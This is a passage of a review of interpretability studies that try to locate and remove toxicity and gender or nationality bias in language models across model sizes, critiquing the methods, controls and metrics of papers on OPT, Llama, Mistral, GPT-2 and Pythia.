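They found a similar result for repeated words and phrases. They asked ChatGPT for prompts likely to cause repetition, such as "Love is something that", and kept 53. They scored each response by dividing its number of different tokens by its total number of tokens, so a lower score means more repetition. All 53 prompts led to scores of about 0.5 or less. Removing some 7,000 individual weights, 0.03% of those in the same MLP layers, raised the average score with little effect on perplexity. Removing 20 whole neurons also helped, but this removed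 about 15,000 incoming weights, roughly twice as many. Selecting by relevance again worked better than selecting by gradient, and selecting with Wanda had little effect.

The repetition result makes it less likely that the method works only for toxicity. It has the same weakness as the toxicity result, because the plotted changes are for the prompts that guided the search. Both results, and all the further toxicity tests in the appendix, come from a single model with 125 million parameters. Hatefi and colleagues also ran their IOI search on this model. Removing attention heads worked badly in that search with every ranking method, and they suggest that OPT needs all its heads for the task.

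### Why the Llama results do not extend the finding

Hatefi and colleagues used larger models too, but for compression, which aims to remove as many weights as possible while keeping the model's general ability. They removed the half of the weights in each row of every weight matrix that had the lowest scores on ordinary C4 text. The table shows perplexity, with mean accuracy on seven standard tests in brackets.

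| Method | TinyLlama (1.1 billion) | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.98 (48.7%) | 5.48 (59.7%) | 6.13 (63.9%) |
| Remove the smallest weights | 24.42 (41.4%) | 16.13 (51.3%) | 206.82 (38.8%) |
| Wanda | 11.52 (45.5%) | 6.94 (55.9%) | 9.86 (57.1%) |
| Relevance | 11.85 (44.7%) | 7.14 (54.7%) | 9.82 (55.2%) |

Relevance scores clearly contain useful information at eight billion parameters, because removing the smallest weights does far more damage than removing those with the lowest scores. But the experiment used no toxic prompts and did not measure toxicity. It identifies weights that the model can do without on general text. The table would look the same even if toxicity were spread evenly over all the remaining weights.

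The compression work points to sample size and memory as practical difficulties for a toxicity search in a larger model. On TinyLlama, relevance gave unstable results with small samples and improved steadily with larger ones, but it overtook Wanda only when Hatefi and colleagues used 8,192 texts. Their toxicity search used 93. Calculating relevance for a single text of 2,048 tokens on TinyLlama also took about 60 gigabytes of memory, compared with 5 for Wanda. Toxic prompts are much shorter, so a search in a larger model should be feasible, but it would still need more memory than the alternatives.

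### Attention heads in models of seven and eight billion parameters

Later studies looked for toxicity directly in larger models, using different methods and mostly examining different components. *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) searched four models with seven or eight billion parameters for the attention heads that matter most for toxicity. Models of this size typically have 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total.

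Wang and colleagues rank heads by the probability of necessity and sufficiency, which is the probability that a text would be toxic with a given feature and not toxic without it. Nobody can observe the same text with and without the feature, so they estimate a lower bound. They fit a linear model that predicts whether a text is toxic from the head's output and 32 numbers that summarise what all the heads have in common, such as the text's topic and style.

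For each text, let a be the amount by which the head's output moves the prediction away from its average, and b the amount by which the shared context moves it. Leaving aside a scaling factor, the head's score is the sum over all texts of:

a² + 2ab

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the text adds 0.15 to the score. If b is −0.1, it adds only 0.03. A head therefore scores well if its output strongly predicts toxicity, especially where the context points the same way. The paper calls these heads causal, but it ranks them by prediction, without intervening on the model. A head could score well because it recognises toxic text given to the model, even if it plays no part in writing any. Wang and colleagues accept that the score alone does not establish the full causal structure, and they test the selected heads by changing them.

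Their main test is steering, which leaves each head in place and adds a fixed list of numbers to its output. This moves the output from its average on toxic text towards its average on non-toxic text. The next table gives the results on ParaDetox, a dataset of toxic sentences paired with polite versions written by people. A classifier scores toxicity from 0 to 1, and GPT-4o-mini rates fluency from 0 to 2.

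| Model | Steered heads | Toxicity | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 36 | 0.475 to 0.364 | 13.0 to 13.4 | 1.47 to 1.37 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18 | 0.387 to 0.348 | 12.9 to 13.9 | 1.78 to 1.78 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 0.310 to 0.248 | 9.4 to 10.5 | 1.83 to 1.70 |
| Qwen-7B | 36 | 0.456 to 0.381 | 12.2 to 12.9 | 1.97 to 1.97 |

Toxicity fell by 10% to 23%, while perplexity rose by 3% to 11%. With the same heads and steering strength, accuracy on a test of school mathematics fell by 3.5 to 5.5 percentage points, for example from 51.4% to 46.7% in LLaMA-3-8B. Two of the researchers rated 60 completions per method without knowing which method had produced them. By their ratings, steering lowered the toxic share in LLaMA-3-8B from 24.0% to 18.4%, a difference of only about three completions.

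Steering 72 heads at twice the strength reduced toxicity in LLaMA-3-8B to 0.01, but perplexity more than doubled and fluency dropped to 0.45. Text that is close to gibberish contains few recognisable insults, so a low toxicity score is weak evidence that steering worked unless the text is still readable.

### Removing heads instead of steering them

Steering shows that a head can influence toxicity, but a developer who wants to delete a circuit needs to know what happens when the head is removed. Wang and colleagues tested removal only in LLaMA-3-8B, with prompts based on ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful statements about social groups. They compared their ranking of heads with one from probes, which are simple classifiers trained to distinguish toxic from non-toxic text using one head's output.

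| Heads removed | Toxicity, their ranking | Perplexity, their ranking | Toxicity, probe ranking | Perplexity, probe ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 13.0 | 0.250 | 13.0 |
| 6 | 0.233 | 12.9 | 0.244 | 19.0 |
| 12 | 0.225 | 14.0 | 0.258 | 17.9 |
| 24 | 0.218 | 15.4 | 0.237 | 16.2 |
| 36 | 0.209 | 16.1 | 0.239 | 30.5 |

Removing six heads lowered toxicity by 7% without raising perplexity. Removing 36, or about 3.5% of all heads, lowered it by 16% but raised perplexity by 24%. Wang and colleagues describe perplexity as staying near its original level, which is accurate for six heads but not for 36. The probe ranking did much worse, so a head whose output makes toxic text easy to recognise does not necessarily help to produce it.

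The removal test did not include a comparison with random heads, so it falls slightly short of the usual standard for localisation. Wang and colleagues did make that comparison for a version of steering that adjusts to each prompt. Steering 36 random heads lowered toxicity by 2%, while steering the 36 selected heads lowered it by 31%, with almost the same perplexity in both cases. Together, the two tests are reasonably good evidence that some heads in LLaMA-3-8B matter much more for toxicity than others. However, removing 36 heads left 84% of the toxicity, which is evidence against a small circuit of heads that produces most of it. Backup heads might account for some of the remainder, as might the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues did not search.

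Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, found a larger effect in Mistral-7B, with a stronger intervention. The matrix that converts the model's final running total into logits contains one list of numbers for each token. They collected toxic words from Mistral's own responses, took the lists for those words, and measured how much of the variation in each head's output a combination of these lists could reproduce. The heads with the highest share have the output that most resembles toxic vocabulary.

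Basile and colleagues then reversed the sign of the selected heads' output, so that the model subtracts what it would normally add. This changes the running total twice as much as removing the heads would. With 32 heads reversed, the number of toxic completions fell by 34% on RealToxicityPrompts and by 51% on a second set of prompts designed to provoke toxic replies. Reversing 32 random heads from the same layers raised the number by 13% on the first set and lowered it by 5% on the second. Reversing the selected heads also reduced the use of toxic words that had not been used to select them.

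The random-head control makes it unlikely that disturbance alone explains the drop, and the OPT-125M study lacks such a control. However, the two studies of larger models do not show that they examine the same circuit. Wang and colleagues select heads that predict whether a text is toxic, while Basile and colleagues select heads that push the model towards toxic words, and a head could easily do one without the other.

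### Where toxicity lies in models of one to three billion parameters

None of the results so far gives much evidence about whether toxicity stays at a similar relative depth in larger models. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) applied the same two methods to five models of one to three billion parameters from different families. One method averages each layer's activations over 2,500 toxic and 2,500 neutral prompts and sums the absolute differences between the two averages. The other compares how strongly the two kinds of prompt affect the gradients in each layer, then edits the weights of the layers with the largest gap.

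| Model | Component | Selected layers | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | Attention | 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 | 0.05 to 0.29 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | MLP | 0, 1, 2, 3, 5 | 0.00 to 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Attention | 19 to 23 | 0.70 to 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MLP | 19 to 23 | 0.70 to 0.85 |

The layers that the gradient method selected, shown in the table, lie near the start of TinyLlama and well past the middle of Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the activation method gave the highest scores to MLP layers 1 to 5, also near the start. Beniwal and Singh's abstract places toxicity mainly in early MLP layers, but the Llama-3.2-3B result does not fit. The results better support their more cautious finding that the location varies between architectures and is hard to pin down. The gradient method selected later layers in the larger model, but the models also differ in training data and design,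 so the difference may have nothing to do with size.

These scores are imperfect measures of location. The difference in activations arises while the model reads a toxic prompt, so it partly reflects the words in the prompt. Beniwal and Singh also label the 10% of neurons with the largest differences in a layer as toxic and calculate those neurons' share of the layer's total difference. If the differences followed a bell curve, the top 10% would account for about 26% of the total, so only a share well above that would suggest a few neurons dominate.

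The weight edits are more informative because they change the model. Editing the selected MLP layers lowered the rate of unsafe responses by 6.4 percentage points in TinyLlama and 5.6 in Llama-3.2-3B. Editing the attention layers raised it by 4.6 and 3.6 points. Beniwal and Singh suggest that the attention edits may cause refusals that the safety classifier marks as toxic. The results could also differ from those of the head studies because Wang and colleagues and Basile and colleagues picked out individual heads. Editing the attention part of a layer affects all its heads, including any that help the model avoid toxic text.

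### No search has covered small and large models in one family

The closest thing to a size comparison within one model family is a short test in *CausalDetox*, which steered Vicuna-13B as well as Vicuna-7B. The results only weakly support Wang and colleagues' claim that the test confirms their approach works in larger models. In Vicuna-13B, the best of four settings lowered toxicity by 4%, from 0.213 to 0.204, and one setting raised it slightly. In Vicuna-7B, the reduction was between 10% and 32%, depending on the prompts.

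The smaller effect does not prove that toxicity is less concentrated in the 13-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues do not name the prompts they used for that model, and in their table they label the method as the older form of steering, which normally selects heads with probes. The reductions given here for both models also come from steering 18 or 36 heads. Thirty-six heads are 3.5% of the total in Vicuna-7B but 2.3% of the 1,600 in Vicuna-13B, so steering the same number of heads in a larger model could explain part of the difference.

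*Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) covers a wider range of sizes but uses models from different families. It tests one method on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with more than two billion parameters. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers looked for features linked to toxicity and steered the model away from them. At the stronger settings, this reduced toxicity by up to 20% more than competing methods, but it could noticeably reduce fluency in GPT-2 Small. This would fit the idea that larger models tolerate such changes better, although two models with different training are not enough to establish it. The features are patterns across many neurons, so the result does not identify heads, neurons or weights that a developer could delete.

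No published study appears to have run the same toxicity search, with the same prompts, on small and billion-parameter models from one family. The OPT family would suit this test because its models range from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. If the share of neurons stayed the same, the 100 neurons in OPT-125M would correspond to about 1,400 of the 524,288 in OPT-6.7B. A researcher could choose neurons using half of the toxic prompts, remove them, measure toxicity on the other half, and compare the result with removing the same number of random neurons. For now, the OPT-125M result and the findings in larger models are separate pieces of evidence, about different components and with different measures of toxicity.

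## Nationality and gender bias from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2

Bias research has a single search that covers both small and large models, which toxicity research lacks. In *Dissecting Bias in LLMs*, Chandna, Bashir and Sen (2025) looked for nationality and gender bias in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, a Meta model from 2023, using the same sentence templates for all three. They ranked each model's edges with EAP, the gradient-based estimate of patching, and concluded that both biases are highly localised in all three models. Their figures, from a June 2025 preprint, support a weaker conclusion. The journal version, by Bashir, Chandna and Sen (2025), has the same abstract.

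| Model | Parameters | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 85M | 12 | 12 | 32,491 |
| GPT-2 Large | 708M | 36 | 20 | 810,703 |
| Llama-2 | 6.5B | 32 | 32 | 1,592,881 |

The parameter counts exclude word embeddings, so they are lower than the usual figures. Llama-2 has about nine times as many parameters as GPT-2 Large but only twice as many edges, because the extra parameters mostly widen each edge. An edge carries 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 4,096 in Llama-2, so selecting 1% of the edges is coarser in the larger model.

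### Prompts, metrics and corrupted inputs

The nationality prompts are "Afghan people are so" and "As expected, Afghan people are so", with 224 nationalities substituted in turn. The gender prompts are "The doctor did a mistake, and everyone scolded" and "The doctor did a miracle, and everyone praised", with 320 professions substituted in turn. For each prompt, Chandna and colleagues took the model's ten most likely next tokens. They used a sentiment classifier to label each nationality completion as positive or negative, and a word list to sort the gender completions into male, female and neutral.

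They compared two metrics, both averaged over the prompts:

- L1 is the total probability of the positive (or male) tokens minus the total probability of the negative (or female) ones.
- L2 is the total probability of the positive (or male) tokens alone.

If the positive tokens have a total probability of 0.12 and the negative ones 0.08, L1 is 0.04 and L2 is 0.12. If patching then moves 0.02 from the positive tokens to the negative ones, L1 falls by 100%, to zero, while L2 falls by 17%, to 0.10. A percentage reduction in bias therefore means little unless we know the metric.

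Chandna and colleagues chose L2 because it usually changed less than L1 when they kept only the important edges. That is a weak reason, because L2 would tend to change less no matter how well the method had chosen the edges. In the example, the same shift in probability changes L1 by 0.04 and L2 by 0.02.

The corrupted version of each prompt had to have the same number of tokens as the original. One option was to replace the nationality with "abc" or the profession with "xyz". The other was to use "Emirati" or "broadcaster", for which the models showed little or no bias. Chandna and colleagues used these neutral words in the rest of their analysis, which makes sense because a meaningless string could disturb the model in ways unrelated to bias.

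Neither metric compares one nationality with another, so a model that called every nationality kind would get a high L2 score without favouring any of them. Llama-2 comes close to this, since its completions were mainly positive for 216 of the 224 nationalities, compared with 92 for GPT-2 Small. On the gender prompts, GPT-2 Small leaned towards male words for 293 of the 320 professions, and Llama-2 for 298. These counts could likewise reflect a general preference for "him" as much as a stereotype about particular jobs.

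The neutral words partly correct for this. An edge scores zero if it carries the same values for "Afghan" and "Emirati", so EAP should not select edges that only help to produce a flattering adjective. But when a model describes both nationalities favourably, EAP has little bias to locate.

### Which layers hold the important edges

The next table lists the layers where Chandna and colleagues found most of the important edges. The relative depths and shares are calculated from their layer numbers.

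| Model | Layers | Relative depth | Share of all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2–6 | 0.18–0.55 | 42% |
| GPT-2 Large | 9, 10, 20, 34, 35 | 0.26, 0.29, 0.57, 0.97, 1.00 | 14% |
| Llama-2 | 0–11, 30–31 | 0.00–0.35, 0.97–1.00 | 44% |

The GPT-2 Small result would be a poor guide to the larger models. In GPT-2 Large, the same relative depth covers layers 7 to 19, which include two of the five listed layers, about as many as expected by chance. In Llama-2, it covers layers 6 to 16, which include six of the 14 listed layers, compared with about five expected by chance.

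The lists are only approximate. Chandna and colleagues describe them as the layers that each contain more than 20% of the important edges, but at most four layers can do that. Even if every edge counts towards the layers at both of its ends, the limit is nine. The Llama-2 list has 14, so they must have used a different cut-off.

Counting edges can also highlight different layers than ranking edges by score. For the nationality prompts in GPT-2 Small, the highest-scoring edge runs from the MLP in layer 11 to the output, although layer 11 is not on the list. The equivalent edge from the last MLP also ranks first in GPT-2 Large for both nationality and gender, and in Llama-2 for gender. Chandna and colleagues list Llama-2's top edges only for gender.

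This component seems to stay in the same place as models grow, but it is probably not specific to bias. The last MLP acts just before the model calculates its logits, so it can affect almost any prediction. Testing this edge on unrelated prompts would show whether it matters more for bias than for other word choices.

For gender, the strongest edges do move to later layers in the larger models. In GPT-2 Small, the top edge connects the input to the MLP in layer 0, and the second for male-biased prompts connects the input to an attention head in the same layer. In GPT-2 Large and Llama-2, the three strongest edges all start in the last four layers. Llama-2 also depends more on a single edge. On the first set of male-biased prompts, its top two edges score 0.247 and 0.056, compared with 0.066 and 0.056 in GPT-2 Small.

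### How large a share of the edges carries the effect

The main evidence for localisation is an ablation test. Chandna and colleagues removed edges in order of score and measured L2. They report that removing 40% of the top edges was enough to lower L2 by more than 90% in GPT-2 Small and Llama-2, while GPT-2 Large needed 60%. They do not say whether these are percentages of all the edges in the model or only of a selected group, such as the 400, 1,000 and 3,000 top edges used in a later experiment.

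| Model | Stated share | If it refers to all edges | If it refers to the selected edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 40% | about 13,000 | 160 |
| GPT-2 Large | 60% | about 486,000 | 600 |
| Llama-2 | 40% | about 637,000 | 1,200 |

The larger numbers are more likely to be right. In the later experiment, corrupting all 400 selected edges in GPT-2 Small lowered bias by at most 36%, so corrupting 160 of them is unlikely to have lowered it by more than 90%, unless the two experiments measured bias differently. An appendix also mentions removing only the top one to ten edges, which would conflict with the later result even more.

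If the percentages do refer to all edges, they show some concentration, but not enough to justify the word "localised". Removing 90% of an evenly spread effect would take 90% of the edges, whereas here it took 40%. But that is still 13,000 edges, and a model that has lost 40% of its connections may no longer write sensible text. L2 would then fall too, because a damaged model is not especially likely to put positive adjectives among its ten most likely tokens. Chandna and colleagues report no comparison with removing random edges.

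The size of the drop is a reason to suspect damage. If every edge carried its value for "Emirati", the model would give its normal completion of "Emirati people are so", with positive and negative words roughly balanced. On the positive-leaning prompts in GPT-2 Small, positive words had about 66% of the combined probability of positive and negative words, so a fall to 50% would be a drop of about a quarter. To get a drop of more than 90%, Chandna and colleagues must have either removed the edges in some other way, perhaps by setting them to zero, or measured the drop on a different scale.

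They also kept the important edges and checked how far L2 moved from its value in the full model, which is closer to the keep-only test of a circuit. With the metric and corruption they chose, the difference was larger in Llama-2 than in GPT-2 Small on all four prompt sets. On positive-leaning nationality prompts, it was 0.04 in GPT-2 Small and 0.21 in Llama-2. The selected edges therefore seem to explain less of what the larger model does, although Chandna and colleagues don't say how many edges they kept. The scale of this test is also uncertain, because one of the Llama-2 differences is 1.06, which is impossible for a difference between two total probabilities.

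### Overlap between biases, sentence forms and fine-tuned models

If a developer removes the edges behind one biased sentence, the benefit should ideally extend to other sentences. Chandna and colleagues tested this by comparing the top edges from different sets of prompts, and found the same pattern in all three models:

- positive and negative versions of the same bias share many edges;
- nationality and gender bias share few or none;
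- the two gender templates share many edges; and
- the two nationality templates share few.

The last result is the most surprising, because adding "As expected," hardly changes the meaning. Different nationalities in the sets could partly explain the result in the GPT-2 models. The extra words raised the number of nationalities with mainly positive completions from 92 to 141 in GPT-2 Small and lowered it from 139 to 69 in GPT-2 Large. This can't explain the result in Llama-2, where the number was 216 for both templates. The gender templates might share more edges because both end with a verb that usually leads to "him" or "her", which makes the grammatical task much the same.

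The few strongest edges overlap more than this summary suggests. In GPT-2 Small, two of the top three edges for positive nationality prompts are the same with and without "As expected,". In GPT-2 Large, the edge from the last MLP to the output ranks first for both nationality and gender. The differences must be mostly further down the rankings, where small changes in score can easily reorder edges. Two random sets of 400 edges from GPT-2 Small would share only about five by chance.

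Chandna and colleagues fine-tuned each model once on positive sentences about every country and once on Shakespeare. Fine-tuning on either text also noticeably changed the top-ranked edges in small and large models, although the Shakespeare text did not change the level of bias.

The fine-tuned models may still produce bias by the same algorithm. If hundreds of edges have nearly equal scores, a small change to the weights could move many of them in or out of the top group while barely changing the computation. Corrupting the old edges in the fine-tuned model would help to settle this. If that still reduced the bias, the change in ranking would matter much less.

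### Side effects of corrupting the edges

To test separability, Chandna and colleagues replaced the values on the top edges with those from a corrupted copy of each input. They then measured the change in bias and in performance on two language tasks. CoLA tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and CoNLL-2003 tests whether it can find the names of people, places and organisations. The table's last column divides the reduction in bias by the loss on CoLA, so a higher number means a better trade-off.

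| Prompts | Model | Bias | CoLA | CoNLL-2003 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality | GPT-2 Small | −35.88% | −22.60% | −20.40% | 1.6 |
| | GPT-2 Large | +8.89% | −3.09% | −6.03% | none |
| | Llama-2 | −9.16% | −2.10% | −0.01% | 4.4 |
| Nationality, "As expected" | GPT-2 Small | −30.37% | −18.13% | −12.63% | 1.7 |
| | GPT-2 Large | −71.30% | −4.67% | −3.37% | 15.3 |
| | Llama-2 | −35.40% | −0.01% | +0.01% | 3,540 |
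| Gender, "mistake" | GPT-2 Small | −21.85% | −0.66% | −2.70% | 33.1 |
| | GPT-2 Large | −2.87% | −6.43% | −0.18% | 0.4 |
| | Llama-2 | −28.84% | −5.70% | −6.28% | 5.1 |
| Gender, "miracle" | GPT-2 Small | −19.86% | −2.55% | −2.83% | 7.8 |
| | GPT-2 Large | −1.15% | −10.00% | −1.23% | 0.1 |
| | Llama-2 | −25.00% | −7.08% | −3.90% | 3.5 |

From GPT-2 Small to Llama-2, the trade-off improves for nationality and worsens for gender. The ratio rises from 1.6 to 4.4 on the first nationality template and falls from 33.1 to 5.1 on the first gender template. The exact ratios are unreliable when the loss is close to zero. The ratio of 3,540, for example, comes from a loss of 0.01%, so it is not evidence that Llama-2 is two thousand times more separable than GPT-2 Small.

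GPT-2 Large's results do not fall between those of the other two models, so size alone does not explain them. Corrupting its top nationality edges made the bias worse on one template and cut it by 71% on the other. Corrupting its top gender edges barely reduced the bias but lowered performance on CoLA, a test of grammatical acceptability, by 6% to 10%.

Chandna and colleagues also corrupted a much larger share of the edges in the smallest model. They corrupted 400 edges (1.23%) in GPT-2 Small, 1,000 (0.12%) in GPT-2 Large and 3,000 (0.19%) in Llama-2. To match the share in GPT-2 Small, they would have needed to corrupt about 10,000 edges in GPT-2 Large and 19,600 in Llama-2. The smaller side effects for nationality in Llama-2 may therefore come from corrupting a smaller share of edges and not from better separation.

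This explanation can't account for the gender results. Corrupting a much smaller share of edges in Llama-2 than in GPT-2 Small reduced gender bias more and did more harm on both language tasks. This is some evidence that gender bias in Llama-2 is concentrated in a smaller share of edges and is harder to separate from language ability. Without a test that corrupts random edges, though, we don't know how much either effect depends on which edges are chosen.

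The side effects also depend on how the study corrupted the language tasks. For CoLA, Chandna and colleagues replaced every noun with "XYZ", which disrupts a sentence far more than changing "doctor" to "broadcaster". The losses may therefore be larger than a milder replacement would cause. Because the method needs a corrupted copy of every input at run time, it does not show what would happen if a developer permanently deleted the edges.

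### Differences between the models other than size

GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large share their training data, tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and basic design, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing GPT-2 Small with Llama-2. In GPT-2 Large, the important layers were in different positions, the share of edges needed was 60% instead of 40%, and the gender trade-off was much worse. GPT-2 Small and Llama-2 both needed 40% of edges, but this match is harder to interpret because the two models differ in many ways besides size.

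Llama-2 was trained on different text from GPT-2 Small, which could change both its completions about a nationality and how it produces them. Its much higher number of positive completions might come from the data, its size or both. That higher number also affects the edge search, because Chandna and colleagues divided the prompts into positive and negative groups separately for each model. Llama-2's negative nationality group has only eight prompts, too few for a reliable comparison with the 132 in GPT-2 Small.

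The tokenizers could matter too. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, compared with 50,257 in GPT-2, so it splits more words into pieces. The study scores only the next token, so the sentiment classifier could receive a whole adjective, such as "hospitable", from one model and only a fragment of it from the other.

The two families also use different activation functions in their MLPs and encode word order differently. Either difference could affect which edges EAP ranks highly, even if the models had learned the same stereotypes.

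### Earlier results in models of seven and eight billion parameters

In *Interpreting Bias in Large Language Models*, Prakash and Lee (2024) had already searched for gender bias in LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, all now several generations old. They used prompts such as "The doctor said that" with 55 stereotyped professions, and patched in values from a profession with the opposite stereotype. A patch counted as successful if it reversed the model's ranking of "he" and "she". The table shows how often this happened.

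| Patched components | LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPs in layers 1–5, at the profession | fewer than in the other two | 75% | 73% |
| Attention in selected layers up to 20 | about 70% | 80% | under 50% |
| MLPs from layer 21 up, at the last word | 0% | 7% | 3% |

Prakash and Lee conclude that early MLPs introduce the bias and that attention then copies it to the end of the sentence. These MLPs are at a relative depth of 0.03 to 0.16, inside the block of layers 0 to 11 that the edge study found in Llama-2. The agreement is fairly weak, because that block covers more than a third of the model and the patch worked less well in LLaMA-2-7B than in the other two models.

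Patching the early MLPs may also change more than the bias. When Prakash and Lee let the patched models continue writing, the text still clearly referred to the original profession in only 40% of 20 samples from LLaMA-3-8B, compared with 75% in LLaMA-2-7B and 55% in Mistral-7B. If the patch makes the model write about a nanny instead of a wrestler, the pronoun would be expected to change too. Another of their examples, "Washing the dishes is the duty of the", has the same problem. Patching layer 1 of LLaMA-3-8B with its values for "car" made "man" more prominent and "woman" less likely, but it may have done so by replacing the dishes with a car. Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, also found gender information concentrated in MLP layers, in three open-weight models. However, a model needs some gender information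 to write accurately about patients, so locating that information is not the same as locating bias.

The attention results give less support for a small circuit. Patching the top 10 to 100 heads never reversed the pronouns, although 100 heads are about 10% of the total in these models. Prakash and Lee had to patch all the heads in the selected layers, an average of 15 layers in LLaMA-3-8B and 18 in the other two models. In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, Vig and colleagues matched the effect of all the heads with only ten. But the prompts in that study tested pronoun resolution, and the model did not have to reverse its preference, so the difference may not be due to model size.

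The two studies seem to disagree most about the late MLPs. In Llama-2, Chandna and colleagues gave their highest gender score to the edge from the last MLP, while Prakash and Lee found that patching the late MLPs never reversed the pronouns in LLaMA-2-7B. Both results can be true if late layers strengthen a preference that already exists. Suppose the logit for "he" is 2.0 higher than for "she" before the last MLP, and that MLP increases the difference to 3.0. Considering only these two words, the probability of "he" rises from 88% to 95%. Removing the MLP's contribution would lower a metric based on probability, but the model would still choose "he".

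Prakash and Lee also tried to reduce the bias by fine-tuning the components they had found on 18,380 sentences with swapped gender words. Before training, all three models favored the stereotype on 99% or more of the profession prompts. Training the early MLPs lowered this to 68% in Mistral-7B but left it at 99% in LLaMA-3-8B and 100% in LLaMA-2-7B. Training the attention components lowered it to 65% in LLaMA-3-8B but only to 99% in LLaMA-2-7B, even though the training adjusted 1.7 billion parameters, about a quarter of that model. Prakash and Lee say their interventions did not compromise overall performance, but they report no perplexity or general language tests for the fine-tuned models.

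## Four tasks across the Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters

The effect of model size is easier to isolate in the Pythia models than by comparing GPT-2 with Llama-2, because the Pythia models were all trained on the same text and share one basic design. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) traced the circuits for four tasks across Pythia model sizes and through training. They conclude that circuits in small models can sometimes help to explain larger ones. Their evidence is strongest for indirect object identification (IOI) and much weaker for gendered pronouns, the task most closely related to bias.

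Each Pythia model comes with 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved at different points in a training run of 300 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues measured performance in models of up to 12 billion parameters, but they searched for circuits only in models of up to 2.8 billion because of the computation that the 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models would have required.

### The tasks and how well the models do them

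| Task | Example prompt | Expected answer | Change in the corrupted prompt | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Mary gives the drink | 70 |
| Gendered pronouns | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | he | "Mary" replaces "Paul" | 70 |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | 33 or later | The war starts in 1701 | 200 |
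| Subject-verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | are | "key" replaces "keys" | 200 |

For IOI and pronouns, the metric is the difference between the logits of the two names or pronouns. The other two tasks use probabilities. The greater-than score, for example, is the total probability of the years 33 to 99 minus that of 00 to 32.

All the models except the smallest finished training with similar scores on each task. This makes the circuits easier to compare, since a larger circuit is unlikely to reflect much better performance. The models also tended to learn each task after a similar amount of training. On gendered pronouns, every model above 70 million parameters learned at roughly the same rate. On IOI, however, the two largest models learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

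### Predicting "he" after "Paul"

Paul is nearly always a man's name, so "he" is normally the right pronoun. But people of any gender can be nurses, so a model that gives "she" a much higher probability than "he" is reproducing a stereotype if the text contains no other information about the nurse.

The same score therefore means something different in the two cases. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 30% and "she" 1%, which is a logit difference of 3.4. That is good performance after "Paul", but it would be a strong gender bias after "The doctor said that". A developer would want to keep the first difference and bring the second closer to zero.

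The two behaviours may still share components, because in both the model has to connect a person with a gender and then choose a pronoun. If the same late heads choose the pronoun for both, the circuit for "Paul" would help a researcher find part of the circuit for "nurse", but removing those heads would also impair the model's choice of ordinary pronouns. If separate early components connect professions with genders, researchers would probably miss them by using name prompts. Tigges and colleagues used only names, so their results don't show how much the two circuits overlap.

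### The search for the smallest circuit

At each checkpoint, Tigges and colleagues scored every edge with EAP-IG, a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients. They then looked for the fewest top-ranked edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance while all other edges carried corrupted values.

The researchers used a binary search to find the smallest number of edges that kept 80% of performance. The search started with a range from one edge to 5% of all edges and halved it at each step. Pythia-160M has about 32,000 edges, counted the same way as for GPT-2, so its upper limit is about 1,600. The search would first test the top 800 edges, then 400 if those kept 80% of performance or 1,200 if they didn't. It would need about 11 tests in total. Pythia-2.8B has about 1.6 million edges and a limit of about 80,000, but it needs only about 17 tests.

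The resulting circuit is the smallest only under certain assumptions. A combination of edges not taken strictly from the top of the list might reach 80% with fewer edges. Binary search also assumes that performance rises steadily as edges are added. Some high-ranking edges make the right answer less likely, so adding one could push a circuit back below 80% and cause the search to miss a smaller circuit. Because the search is limited to 5% of the edges, it would never find a circuit that needed 8%, so the small size of the circuits is partly a result of the method.

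A small share of edges can also involve most of the model's heads. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the circuit plain EAP found for gendered pronouns in GPT-2 Small contained only 6% of the edges, but those edges connected 74% of the heads and all 12 MLPs. That circuit would not be small for a developer who wanted to remove whole heads.

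### Larger models have larger circuits

Tigges and colleagues counted the nodes (attention heads and MLPs) in each circuit and compared the count with model size. The correlation was 0.9 for greater-than, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.6 for gendered pronouns. A correlation of 1 would mean that the count rises in a straight line with model size, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

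They describe this as a diffusion of roles, in which a larger model uses more heads of the same kind instead of fewer, more specialised ones. However, larger models usually have more heads overall. The appendix plots the number of nodes in each circuit but not the total in each model, so it does not show whether the circuits also grow as a share of the model. Those totals can be found in the published designs of the Pythia models.

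| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Heads and MLPs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | 8 | 54 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 156 |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 408 |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 8 | 144 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 16 | 408 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 32 | 1,056 |

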